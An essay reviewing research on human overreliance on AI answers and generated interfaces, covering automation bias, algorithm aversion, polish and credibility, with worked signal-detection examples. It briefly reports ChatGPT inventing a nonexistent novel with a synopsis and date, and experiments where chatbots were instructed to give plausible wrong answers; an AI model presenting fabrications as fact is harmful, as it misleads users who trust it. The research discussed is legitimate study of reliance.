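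Students' chat histories are evidence of what they do, not just what they say they do. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 10,536 messages from one academic year in the ChatGPT accounts of 36 undergraduates. The students frequently accepted the structure of an answer while rejecting its specifics, a habit the paper calls "trust the form, verify the content". They ran code to see whether it worked and compared explanations with what they already knew. One student paused several times during a 62-turn geology session to ask whether an answer was right. Users who treated generated interfaces this way would accept the layout and check the figures.

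The researchers found this kind of vigilance in only 7 of the 36 students, which weakens the argument. In another exchange, a student did not challenge ChatGPT when it recommended a novel that did not exist and supplied a synopsis and publication date. The student asked where to find the book, and ChatGPT suggested bookshops or libraries. The student then asked one unrelated question and stopped. Ammari and colleagues interpret such exits as a quiet loss of trust, but the student may equally have believed the book existed and gone to look for it.

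All of these conversations were in text, where form and content are fairly easy to separate. They are harder to separate in a calculator, because the choice of fields and the formula are part of its form but are also claims about what matters and how to calculate it. Someone who checks only the numbers would miss a mistake in either.

*DuetUI* (Xu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates an interface for a task, such as planning a trip, and revises it as the user works. In a study, 24 people tried the system alongside a commercial design tool, and 16 of them raised concerns about trust in interviews. One said that incorrect information had destroyed their trust in the system, and that "that trust is very hard to win back". This is only one person's remark, and some participants mistook the simulated data that the system used in place of live services for factual errors.

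Other participants were more relaxed. One admitted thinking "I'll just pick one" when the options were similar, which may have been sensible, and another liked a button that let them "be lazy". Twenty of the 24 participants said they would use DuetUI every day.

Even if the participant who lost trust had found a real error, they lost trust only because they noticed it. Someone who missed the same error on the same page would have kept their trust, and an interview would not have recorded the error. Losing trust also does nothing to correct errors a user has already accepted, though it protects her from later ones.

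There is also direct evidence that doubts don't always change behaviour. The students in Skitka's flight experiment underrated their aid but followed its advice anyway. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that links a chatbot's claims about research papers to the evidence for them. In a test with 26 people, participants reported less trust in the model with this interface than with an ordinary one, but their reliance did not change significantly. A sample this small could miss a modest change. One explanation the researchers offer is that learning the new interface took attention away from the writing task.

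*Verification Without Distrust* (2026) suggests another reason for the gap. People may check chatbot answers out of habit, whatever they think of the chatbot. If so, optimists would make a stronger case by showing that people keep checking when answers move from text to interfaces than by showing that people distrust chatbots.

### Algorithm aversion

A sudden loss of trust after one error is an example of what psychologists call algorithm aversion, the tendency to avoid an algorithm's judgement even when it is better than a human's. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that this tendency is especially strong after people have seen the algorithm perform, even if they saw it beat a human forecaster. People lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who had made the same mistake.

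The preference for algorithmic advice is far from universal. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reviewed earlier experiments, whose results were mixed. For example, people relied on friends more than on recommendation software for matters of taste such as books, films and jokes. A later analysis of more than 160 studies, which MIT summarised in *How we really judge AI*, found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and the task does not call for personal treatment, and avoid it otherwise. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from about 76,000 participants and found a small average aversion, about a fifth of a standard deviation. They concluded that the aversion depends strongly on context, is changing quickly and is often an artefact of how researchers study it.

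Most of this research concerns a choice between a machine and a person, but a chatbot user more often chooses between accepting an answer and spending time checking it. Someone who would much prefer a doctor's advice may still accept a chatbot's at midnight, when a doctor is hard to reach.

Where aversion occurs, it lowers overreliance only by making people reject more answers, both right and wrong. In the invented example of 200 answers, people using the interface accepted 95% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. Suppose a bad experience moves their threshold for accepting an answer to the neutral point (c = 0) but leaves their ability to tell right from wrong unchanged (d′ = 1.39). They would then accept about 76% of the right answers and 24% of the wrong ones. Overreliance would fall by more than half, but underreliance would rise from 5% to 24%, and correct judgements would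 fall from 168 to 151. That might still be an improvement for medical advice.

Generated interfaces may also weaken people's aversion to algorithms. In a follow-up study, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it slightly. Sliders and editable fields offer a similar sense of control. Even if they help people find errors, they could also make people more forgiving of those errors.

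### One name for many designs

Generated interfaces include both a table that links every value to its source and a single large number with a "best choice" badge. On the third view, it makes little sense to ask what effect these share, because particular features change reliance, and the format matters only by making some features more common and others rarer.

Much of the evidence fits this view, including the effects of commands and confidence displays in the icing experiments. Biswas and Lin's review of earlier experiments also fits it. Explanations can increase reliance without improving decisions, while access to sources may help people identify wrong answers. Citations can increase trust even when they support a claim only weakly. Text answers and generated interfaces can both include all of these features. Figliè and colleagues also warn that their results may reflect the particular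 dashboard and chatbot they tested.

A simple formula expresses the idea. If the effects of the features add up, then the change in overreliance from switching formats is:

Δ = Σ (gᵢ − tᵢ) × eᵢ

Here gᵢ is the share of generated interfaces with feature i, tᵢ is the share of text answers with it, and eᵢ is the change in overreliance it causes. Suppose a prominent recommendation raises overreliance by 10 percentage points and visible source data lowers it by 15, and that 30% of text answers have the recommendation and 10% have the data.

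| | Pages with a recommendation | Pages with source data | Change in overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | 80% | 20% | 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 × 15 = +3.5 points |
| Product B | 30% | 60% | 0 × 10 − 0.5 × 15 = −7.5 points |

Both products generate interfaces, and they have opposite effects. A study of either one would give a misleading answer about the other.

This is the most convincing of the three arguments, but it doesn't make the original question meaningless. A company's instructions to its model tend to give its pages a stable mix of features, and we can still ask whether pages with that mix increase overreliance. Google's prototype instructions, for instance, call for polish on every page but don't require visible sources.

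The view is also hard to apply because nobody has good estimates of eᵢ for most features. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) notes that few user studies have compared different kinds of supporting information. Without estimates of eᵢ, defenders of the view could explain any result by pointing to some feature. To make the view testable, they have to list the relevant features in advance and predict that text and interfaces with the same features will produce the same overreliance.

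Visual polish is the biggest problem for this view, because nearly every generated interface has it. If polish alone makes people accept more wrong content, then generated interfaces generally have a feature that increases overreliance, although other features could outweigh it. One DuetUI participant said they hadn't noticed the aesthetics and cared only that the page was simple and easy to use. But people can't reliably report the influence of something they didn't notice, so only an experiment that varies the polish and keeps the content fixed can settle the question.

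## Do findings from cockpits and clinics apply to chatbot users?

The four predictions rest mainly on studies of people who flew simulated aircraft or monitored equipment. Someone who asks a chatbot about a mortgage differs from them in at least six ways, most of which should strengthen automation bias.

| Condition | Cockpit or clinic | Chatbot | Likely effect on the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of tasks | One narrow task | Almost any task | Stronger |
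| Users | Mostly trained operators | The general public | Slightly stronger |
| Competing tasks | Several at once | Often only one | Weaker |
| Reliability | Fairly stable, sometimes known | Varies with the question | Probably stronger |
| Accountability | Users answer for the result | Users usually answer to nobody | Slightly stronger |
| Layout | Fixed | New for each request | Probably stronger, but untested |

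### Tasks, training and attention

An icing aid does one job, and the pilot has other instruments to check it against, but a chatbot answers questions on almost any subject, including many where the user has nothing to compare the answer with. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) lists this generality among the differences between generative AI and earlier aids such as navigation apps. The researcher Steven Shaw, quoted by Wharton Executive Education (2026), says that AI "carries few markers of doubt" whatever the subject. The evidence that this strengthens the bias is indirect and comes mainly from the icing experiment's results in unfamiliar conditions.

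Chatbot users' lack of training probably matters less than one might expect. The students in Skitka's flight experiment weren't trained operators either, and got only instructions and two five-minute practice runs. Parasuraman and Manzey's review found the bias in experts as well as beginners.

Having few competing tasks is the one condition that should make chatbot users less prone to overreliance, since people in the monitoring studies missed few failures when they had no other job. But Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, found that people often relied too much on a chatbot even with nothing else to do. They gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles with tempting wrong answers. On most of the puzzles, people could consult a chatbot, which had hidden instructions to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. When people consulted it and it was wrong, they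 adopted its answer 73% of the time.

The difference may come from how much work checking takes. A person monitoring a gauge only has to look at it, but a person checking the answer to a puzzle has to solve the puzzle. Chatbot users often have to work out the answer themselves to check it, so having a single task may not protect them much from overreliance.

Based on the shares that Shaw and Nave report, a 30-second deadline raised the adoption of the chatbot's wrong answers only from about 76% to 80%. The deadline had a larger effect on people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer, who more often replaced it with a wrong answer of their own.

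### Does accountability make people check?

Unlike pilots and doctors, most chatbot users don't have to answer to anyone for their mistakes, though they may suffer the consequences themselves. If accountability makes people check, its absence would strengthen the bias, but the experimental evidence that it does is mixed.

Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, reported benefits among people who perceived themselves as accountable. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation bias*, found that making professional pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, whatever the researchers had told them. Feeling accountable may have made them more careful, or the feeling may just be more common among careful pilots.

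A more recent experiment used a dashboard, which is closer to a generated interface. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, asked 93 people, mostly students, to choose the best five of ten job applicants for each of two posts. The dashboard rated the applicants, and the researchers planted three wrong ratings in each set. Participants could find the mistakes only by opening the pages behind the overview. One group read that they were legally responsible for the decision and would have to justify it. Another group read a warning that similar systems make errors and an instruction to check the ratings.

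People in the responsibility group felt more responsible than the control group but did not check significantly more. The warning about errors increased some kinds of checking. In the first task, people who had read it opened an average of 15 detailed pages, compared with 8 in the control group. They also rated their own decisions more highly, but they did not choose significantly better applicants in either task. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement. Still, the warning is a doubtful remedy for overreliance, since it made people more satisfied with their decisions without clearly improving them.

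Money and feedback worked better. In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave offered some participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them after every puzzle whether they were right.

| When people consulted the chatbot | No reward or feedback | Reward and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Wrong answers followed (overreliance) | 80.0% | 57.7% |

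Most changes described so far made people more or less willing to accept all advice, right or wrong. With the reward and feedback, people followed more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Their ability to tell the two apart (d′ in signal detection) rose from about 0.3 to 1.2, while their threshold for accepting an answer (c) moved only from about −1.0 to −0.8. This is probably because they worked harder on the puzzles, since their accuracy without the chatbot also rose from 42% to 64%.

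The experiment can't separate the effect of the reward from that of the feedback. *Raising the Stakes* (2024) found that performance pressure improved the decisions people made with AI, which suggests that motivation alone can help. A chatbot user with money or health at stake has that motivation, but she rarely finds out within seconds that an answer was wrong and may never find out.

### Learning when to doubt the machine

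People can learn how often an aid fails if its reliability is stable and they see its failures. A chatbot's accuracy varies with the question, and its failures don't match what people find difficult. It may summarise a long contract well and then miscount the letters in a word. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested how people respond to such failures.

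In one experiment, 577 Americans saw an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding exactly what they think the chance is worth.

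| Failures seen, out of ten | Average bid | Expected reward at the success rate shown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

The last column is a rough benchmark, because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have expected to do worse than the demonstration. Even so, bids fell by only 6 cents while the expected reward fell by 20, so people reacted to errors in the right direction, but weakly.

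Anthis and colleagues expected failures on easy diagrams to discourage people more than failures on hard ones, but the average bids were 23 cents after easy failures and 25 cents after hard ones, and that difference could be due to chance. The experiment measured whether people wanted to use the tool, not whether they accepted wrong outputs. The researchers also told participants which diagrams were wrong, whereas chatbot users have to find errors themselves.

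To explain the result, Anthis and colleagues propose that reliance depends partly on how clearly people perceive what a tool can and can't do. People can learn this through experience, even when the tool is nothing like a human. For example, pocket calculators don't confuse people, even though they are superhuman at arithmetic and can't do anything else.

A changing layout could make it harder for users to apply what they have learned about a model's mistakes. Suppose a model often gets property tax wrong. Someone who has caught the mistake twice in the same calculator knows which box to check the third time. If the model builds a new calculator for each request, the tax may have its own box, be included in a monthly total or be missing. The user can still remember that the model is bad at taxes, but she has to find the tax before she can check it. A clinician who uses the same screen every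 day can learn that one field is often out of date, but someone who uses a page only once has no chance to learn which parts of it are unreliable.

This is an inference, since none of these experiments compared a fixed layout with a changing one. The effect could also be the opposite, because a familiar screen lets people stop looking at parts that have always been right, while a new one may make them read more carefully. If the inference is correct, tools that assemble pages from a fixed library of components should have an advantage, as long as each component looks much the same every time.

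### An assistant that turns deceptive

Experience can also mislead people. Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026), in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, asked 917 people nine questions each about short news and history videos. One group had only the videos. A second could also ask a chatbot that had processed the videos. A third had the same chatbot, but the researchers instructed it to give plausible wrong answers in the last of three rounds, and it did so more than 90% of the time. People could check any answer by watching the video, which lasted under a minute for some participants and one to five minutes for others.

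For the longer videos, the results were:

| | Correct after watching the relevant part | Correct without watching it | Average confidence, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 86% | 50% | About 4.5 |
| Helpful AI | 93% | 85% | About 4.5 |
| Deceiving AI | 81% | 17% | About 4.5 |

People who relied on the deceiving assistant did much worse than people who had neither AI nor the relevant part of the video. Confidence was slightly lower among people who hadn't watched that part, but it hardly depended on whether they had an assistant or whether the assistant was honest.

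Participants chose whether to watch the video, so the gap between those who did and those who didn't may partly reflect other differences between the two groups. The assistant also switched suddenly to almost constant deception, whereas a chatbot's ordinary errors are scattered among right answers. The switch does resemble what happens when a user moves from a subject the model handles well to one it handles badly. Over the three rounds, participants increasingly skipped the video and went straight to the assistant, so more of them had stopped checking by the time it began to deceive them.

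Some people did become suspicious, but few checked the deceiving assistant, even though it was nearly always wrong. With short videos, people asked the assistant and then watched the relevant part of the video for 7.9% of answers with the helpful assistant and 15.7% with the deceiving one.

### Why better models don't end the problem

Users of a more accurate model see fewer wrong answers, but they also have less reason to check for them. In the earlier mortgage example, a check was worth up to $20 to a user who put the chance of a mistake at 5%. If a better model lowers that chance to 0.5%, the same check is worth up to $2, and she may reasonably skip it. When errors are rare, she also gets little practice in recognising them.

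A more accurate model can still leave people better off overall, even if they catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose the error rate falls from 10% to 1%, and users respond by accepting 90% of the errors instead of 50%, so overreliance nearly doubles. Out of 1,000 answers, they now accept 9 wrong ones instead of 50. The danger is greatest when people carry a habit of not checking from easy questions to harder ones, where the model is less accurate or a mistake does more harm.

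Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that people with a very good algorithm can do worse than people with a mediocre one. He tested this by having 181 professional recruiters review 44 résumés with AI of different quality. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort and assessed candidates less accurately. According to the Harvard Digital Data Design Institute, those with the lower-quality AI tended not to select the recommended candidate automatically.

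Such a reversal is most likely when the person has something to add. A recruiter may notice things in a résumé that the algorithm missed, but only if she reads it. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar tax rule has less to add, so she will usually gain from a more accurate model even if she checks it less.

### Which predictions carry over

The prediction that people overrely more when answers are harder to check carries over best to chatbot users. Møller and colleagues varied how long checking took by randomly assigning people to short or long videos. In the round with the deceiving assistant, people answered 45% of the questions about short videos without watching the relevant part, and 60% of those about long ones. Longer videos also made the questions harder, so checking time may not explain the whole difference, but the participants were members of the public using a current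 kind of chatbot.

The prediction that recommendations are riskier than plain data is less certain to apply to chatbot users. They seldom make decisions under the time pressure pilots face in a simulated stall, so the effect should be smaller for them.

Experiments with chatbots strengthen the general worry about overreliance, but they make it harder to assess the prediction that interfaces cause more of it than text does. Without rewards or feedback, Shaw and Nave's participants followed 80% of the wrong answers they got from an ordinary text chatbot. On questions like those, a generated interface could raise overreliance by 20 percentage points at most. It could raise it more where people now check text fairly carefully.

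The prediction about realism and integration gains the least support. Kupfer and colleagues found that people who saw a single matching score for each applicant spent less time on the dashboard's overview than people who saw three separate ratings. The shorter time might reflect less careful thought, but one number also takes less time to read than three.

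## Does a polished look make wrong content more believable?

Generated interfaces cause worry partly because they look polished, and none of the cockpit experiments varied polish. Polish could make wrong content more believable in three ways. Readers may take good design as a sign of a competent source. They may mistake ease of reading for truth, which psychologists explain through processing fluency, or how easy something feels to take in. Or they may trust a page more because its charts and formulas make it look scientific. The quality of the evidence varies a good deal among the three, and some of the best-known results failed to replicate.

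### Good design as a sign of a competent source

A visitor to an unfamiliar finance website can't easily tell whether its advice is sound, but she can quickly see whether it looks professional. She may reason that an attractive site took money and care to build, that people who take such care are probably competent, and that their advice is therefore likely to be right. The last step is the weakest, since a competent organisation can still publish a wrong figure.

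In *How Do People Evaluate a Web Site's Credibility?* (2002), Fogg, Soohoo and colleagues asked 2,684 people to compare two live websites on the same subject, rank them by credibility and comment on each. The study covered 100 sites in ten categories, and the researchers sorted the 2,440 comments by topic.

| Topic | Share of comments that mention it |
|---|---|
| Look of the site (layout, typography, images, colours) | 46.1% |
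| Structure of the information | 28.5% |
| Accuracy of the information | 14.3% |
| Who runs the site | 8.8% |
| Privacy policy | Under 1% |

In their comments, some participants judged how much effort had gone into a site by how it looked. One wrote that a site looked childish, as if somebody had "put [it] together in 5 minutes".

These figures measure what people noticed, not how much it changed their judgement. A comment on design could be praise or criticism, and a person who mentioned the colours may have ranked the sites by something else. The sites were also real, so the better-looking ones may have been better in other ways.

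In a parallel study, 15 health and finance experts assessed the same sites in their own fields. They cared far less about appearance and more about the quality of the information. Appearance may therefore matter most to people who can't judge the content.

For *Visualizing Trust*, Song, Cho and colleagues took published charts with decorated bars and made a plain version of each with the same data and layout. Some originals had a cartoon style, with hand-drawn bars and lettering, and others used images of real objects. The researchers asked 148 people to rate how credible they found each chart's message from 1 to 7. Plain charts averaged 5.04, charts with images 4.88 and cartoon charts 3.76.

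When people chose the more credible of two versions of a chart, the odds of their picking a plain chart over a cartoon one were about 15 to 1. They showed no significant preference between plain charts and charts with images. In a second experiment, 160 people ranked six designs of the same data. Colour raised a chart's rank, while hand-drawn lettering and cartoon bars lowered it. The paper is inconsistent about whether bars made from images raised or lowered credibility.

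Several participants explained their choices by how much effort they thought had gone into a chart. One trusted a chart with images more because "someone was paid to make this aesthetically pleasing". So some people do infer competence from polish, but the more elaborate charts didn't get higher ratings overall in this experiment. Other participants thought the plain charts were more serious or more faithful to the data.

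People found amateurish-looking charts much less credible than clean, plain ones, but they found more elaborate charts no more credible. A chatbot's text answer is already clean and plain. If the same pattern holds for generated pages, a page's looks would add little credibility, though a badly made page could lose some.

### Ease of reading and the feeling of truth

The fluency explanation is that readers may take ease of reading as a hint that a statement is true, without reasoning about who made the page. A clear statement is easy to read, and readers feel that ease without knowing where it comes from. Familiar statements are also easy to read, and statements people have heard many times are true more often than not, so readers may rely on the ease when they have nothing else to go on.

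In a 1999 experiment, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz varied only the legibility of short claims. They showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background. People judged the easy-to-read statements true more often than chance, and the hard-to-read ones true at about chance level. The colour gave people no reason to believe a claim, so the result is good evidence that appearance alone can affect belief.

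This finding is weaker evidence about generated interfaces. The statements were obscure, and the participants had nothing to lose by being wrong. A chatbot's text answer also appears in dark type on a light background (or the reverse), so it is about as legible as anything on a generated page. A page that replaces four paragraphs with one large figure is easier to take in than the text, but a page with six panels and a row of filters probably isn't. If fluency increases belief, then people should believe some generated interfaces more than text and others less.

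Legibility should make both true and false statements more believable, so it would lower people's threshold for accepting a claim (c) without changing their ability to tell true claims from false ones (d′).

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, apply the idea to language models. They argue that readers fall into a "Fluency Trap", in which they go on trusting fluent writing although a model can now produce it whether or not it is true. They had 81 people rate the truth of short texts. Without any cue about the evidence behind a text, people gave fluent fabrications an average of 6.28 and true texts 5.78, a difference that could easily be due to chance. (An idealised display of the supporting evidence separated the two clearly.)

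The ratings show that people couldn't spot the fabrications, but not that fluency was the reason, because both kinds of text being compared were fluent. People might have done just as badly with clumsily written text. To test whether fluency made the fabrications more believable, the researchers would have needed to present the same fabrications in good and bad prose.

### Charts, formulas and brain images

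A chart could make a claim more believable even if it adds no information. Readers have seen bar charts in scientific reports, so they may take a chart as a sign that somebody measured something, and a claim based on measurements seems safer to believe than an opinion.

The best-known evidence comes from three experiments by Aner Tal and Brian Wansink of Cornell University, described in *People Are More Swayed by Things That Look Sciencey* (Preston, 2014). In the first, 61 people read about an imaginary drug that cut the chance of catching a cold from 87% to 47%. Half also saw a simple bar chart of those two numbers. About 68% of the people who had only the text said the drug really reduced illness, compared with 97% of those who also had the chart. The two groups' ratings of how well the drug worked differed much less.

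In the second experiment, Tal and Wansink repeated the numbers in the text for people who had no chart, to check whether repetition explained the result. The chart still raised ratings of the drug, although both groups remembered the numbers equally well. The chart had a larger effect on people who said they believed in science. The third experiment used a chemical formula instead of a chart. People who saw the formula expected the drug to work for almost six hours, compared with a little under four hours for people who didn't see it.

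With only about 30 people per group, the large gap between 68% and 97% amounts to about ten doubters in one group and one in the other. Dragicevic and Jansen (2017), in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, repeated the comparison four times with a total of 623 people on two crowdsourcing platforms. Text with a chart was no more persuasive than text alone, and sometimes less. The chart seemed to help people understand how effective the drug was, but only very slightly.

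Researchers disagree about how to analyse answers on a rating scale, so the choice of statistics might have hidden an effect. Kay and Dragicevic therefore analysed the four experiments in nine ways in *A Multiverse Reanalysis of Likert-Type Responses*. All nine analyses showed no detectable difference in three of the experiments and a clear advantage for text without the chart in the fourth (p = 0.00013 on the test that Tal and Wansink had used). This rules out the choice of statistics as the explanation, but it is not a further replication, because it uses the same data and shares an author.

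Since 2018, Preston's article has carried a note that mentions the failed replication and adds that journals had retracted or corrected many of Wansink's papers because of data problems. The original finding is now weak evidence. *Visualizing Trust* cites earlier research in which news articles with charts seemed more credible than articles without them. But a chart in a news article usually adds information, so readers may be right to give it some weight.

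In 2008, David McCabe and Alan Castel had people read short articles about brain research, each with a brain image, a bar chart or no picture. People thought the scientific reasoning made more sense when the article came with a brain image, but a bar chart didn't have that effect. This was evidence against the idea that any scientific-looking picture makes an article more convincing.

Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013) tried to build on the finding but could not reproduce it, as they report in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*. According to *The Replication Crisis*, part of a Lumen Learning psychology course, they found no hint of an effect in their first attempt, with 197 people. They went on to run ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people, combined the results with the original data, and found that the brain image had little or no influence. *Free Will and the Brain Disease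 Model of Addiction* lists further failures to replicate the original finding.

Scientific words have been more persuasive than scientific pictures. *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom*, a review, describes experiments by Deena Weisberg and colleagues in which people read good and bad explanations of psychological findings. Adding an irrelevant remark about the brain made the bad explanations more satisfying but didn't change how satisfying the good ones were. The effect also appeared in a class of students, and later work found that it didn't depend on jargon or the length of the explanation.

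That pattern is worse than a general rise in belief. If irrelevant detail makes only the bad explanations more convincing, people become less able to tell them from good ones (d′ falls), and they don't accept more right answers to offset the harm. But a text answer can include irrelevant detail as easily as a generated page can, so this part of the research gives no reason to think that moving from text to interfaces makes the problem worse.

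### What people trust in chatbot answers

Chatbot users respond to qualities other than accuracy. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed people pairs of AI answers to the same question, one designed to be better than the other. The better answer used relevant sources that covered the question well, while the worse one used sources that were only partly relevant, or only what the model had retained from training. People said which answer they trusted more, then saw the same pair again with a truthful explanation of each answer's sources or gaps.

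Without explanations, people trusted the better answer more in only 84 of 300 comparisons, though some of the other 216 were ties. With explanations, the number rose to 165. According to their comments, people often preferred a worse answer because it was clearer, more detailed or easier to act on. Specific examples made an answer seem trustworthy even when the examples were wrong.

Six of the experiment's 21 participants completed every set of questions, and they supplied 180 of the 300 judgements. Łajewska and Balog also did not vary clarity or detail, but learned about both from what participants wrote. People may give a respectable reason for a choice they made on other grounds. The worse answers in this experiment were poorly sourced or incomplete, but not necessarily wrong.

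Every answer in the study was text. If clarity and useful detail make people trust an answer, a model can provide both in a paragraph. A generated page might provide more of both, but then any added trust would come partly from the content of the answer as well as its look.

A larger pair of German experiments compared formats using a conversation about whether sunscreen with nanoparticles is safe. In February 2024, the researchers showed 1,059 people either a dynamic or a static version. In the dynamic version, messages appeared one after another, with typing indicators. In the static version, the whole text appeared at once under headings, much like a page. Half of the people in each format believed the answers came from a chatbot, and half believed they came from a scientist.

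People considered the dynamic version more objective than the static one (a standardised effect of 0.19), although the researchers had expected the opposite. They also considered its source more trustworthy and its information more credible. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the source's trustworthiness at 5.64 when the words were attributed to a scientist and 5.11 when the same words were attributed to a chatbot.

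This counts against the idea that a page has more authority than a chat just because it looks like a page. But the static version had no charts, controls or professional design, so the comparison tests layout and timing more than polish. People also watched the conversation without asking any questions themselves. And the information was correct, so readers who found it more credible were not mistaken.

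The same researchers tested a disclaimer in October 2023. Of 508 people who read the sunscreen conversation, half also saw a notice saying that the chatbot's training data was unknown and might be of poor quality. The notice did not significantly affect how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found the information. More than half of the participants later failed a question about the notice, but leaving them out did not change the result.

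The experiment makes it harder to say how much harm chatbot companies do when they make their warnings less prominent. Kereopa-Yorke (2025), in *Engineering Trust, Creating Vulnerability*, examined the earliest screens of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Grok and the screens in use at the time of the study. An early version of ChatGPT gave a whole column to its limitations. By March 2025, all five products displayed their abilities prominently and their warnings in smaller, paler type at the edge of the screen.

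Kereopa-Yorke also catalogued design choices that could signal authority, such as greeting the user by name, using a spare layout that suggests competence, or displaying the branding of a familiar office suite. Three people coded the screens independently and agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement). The analysis establishes what companies display, but it included no measurements of users, so it can't show whether a pale disclaimer or a spare layout changes what anyone believes.

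One experiment shows how hard it can be to measure the effect of an interface's appearance on trust. In *Exploring the Influence of User Interface on User Trust in Generative AI*, Ahmadianmanzary and Ouhbi had nine students use three chat tools that differed in avatar and font. ChatGPT wrote the answers for all three, and a hidden person passed them on. The researchers discarded two sessions, one because the hidden person sent duplicate messages and the other because a tool failed to display the whole conversation. Five of the remaining seven students named the tool with a mechanical logo and a robotic font as the least trustworthy.

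Yet the same seven students had also rated each tool straight after using it. On "I find this tool trustworthy", the robotic version averaged 3.9 out of 5, as high as either of the others. It scored lower than the others on whether the interface inspired confidence (3.0, compared with 3.4 and 3.6) and whether students felt comfortable conversing with the tool (3.4, compared with 4.1 and 4.0). With only seven people, all of these differences are weak evidence. But the students may have disliked the robotic design without trusting the tool any less, until they had to compare it with the others.

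### Polish as a signal that no longer costs anything

A different argument is that polish has become more dangerous even if people respond to it as they always did. This argument draws on the economics of signalling, which Michael Spence developed in the 1970s to explain how employers judge applicants whose ability they can't see. A signal is informative when it takes good applicants little effort and bad ones too much to be worthwhile. If a careful application takes an able programmer an hour and a weak one a whole day, only the able one will bother, so employers can treat a careful application as evidence of ability.

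Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, found this pattern on Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for single jobs. They measured how closely each written proposal for a coding job matched the advertisement. Before language models were common, matching the advertisement one standard deviation more closely raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as bidding $26 less (bids ran from $30 to $250). Employers had good reason to care about the match, because a closer one reflected more effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would finish the job.

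After language models spread, a well-matched proposal no longer predicted success. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, those that took less effort tended to match better. To estimate the harm, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the earlier market and removed the proposals from it. Without proposals, employers in the model hired workers from the top fifth in ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often.

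Bayes' rule shows what the same change does to a reader who judges web pages by their looks:

P(sound | polished) = (s × a) ÷ [s × a + (1 − s) × b]

Suppose half of all mortgage calculators are sound, and that 80% of the sound ones and 20% of the unsound ones look polished. Then a polished calculator has an 80% chance of being sound. If language models make every calculator look polished, that chance falls to 50%. A reader who still assumes it is 80% overestimates it by 30 percentage points.

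Within a single chatbot, polish may never have indicated whether the content was correct. If a model is meant to give every page the same finish, as Google's prototype is, its wrong pages will look about as polished as its correct ones.

The argument also assumes that people keep trusting the signal after it has lost its value, but evidence from Freelancer.com suggests otherwise. Galdin and Silbert found that employers' willingness to pay for a well-matched proposal fell sharply once language models became common. Unlike chatbot users, these employers saw many proposals side by side and soon learned whether the work was any good. Someone who uses one mortgage calculator may not discover for years that it left out a tax. So people can learn to discount a signal that has become easy to produce, but probably more slowly when they seldom see the results. Their study was about tailored writing,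 and people may respond differently to visual design.

### How large the effect of looks alone could be

None of these experiments counted how many wrong chatbot answers people accepted in a plain and a polished version. Most of them measured credibility on a rating scale, so any figure for overreliance needs a conversion. A rough one is to assume that a difference in ratings, measured in standard deviations, shifts every answer's impression of soundness by the same amount. Applied to the readers of text in the invented example of 200 answers, who accepted 85% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, that gives:

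| Shift in favour of the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 40% |
| 0.1 standard deviations | 87% | 44% |
| 0.2 standard deviations | 89% | 48% |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 94% | 60% |
| 1 standard deviation | 98% | 77% |

Only the comparison of plain charts with cartoon ones comes near the bottom row, with a gap of roughly one standard deviation. That gap fairly indicates the effect when a model's work looks childish or broken. It overstates the effect of making a plain, competent answer more attractive, because the charts with images scored about a tenth of a standard deviation below the plain ones.

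The failed replications also limit how large the effect of a chart can be. A sample of 623 people would usually have been enough to detect an effect of about 0.2 standard deviations if it had been the same in all four experiments. The one clear difference favored the version without a chart. The work on brain images, with three times as many people, found little or no effect. In the sunscreen experiment, the version that looked more like a page was less credible.

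These experiments support an average effect of looks alone between zero and 0.2 standard deviations. In the example, that would raise overreliance from 40% to at most 48%. Raising it to 60%, as in the original example, would take a shift of 0.5 standard deviations, and nothing in these experiments suggests that polish would have an effect that large. The effect may well be larger for people who know nothing about the subject, as the contrast between experts and consumers in the website study suggests, and smaller for people who can quickly see that a figure is wrong.

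## Do people check generated charts and tools less?

Even if looks alone change belief only a little, people might still check a generated page less than text, perhaps because they are busy using it or see nothing on it to question. The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), which covers 9,830 conversations with Claude, each with several exchanges, from one week in January 2026. A language model checked each conversation for 11 behaviours that Anthropic regards as signs of skilled use.

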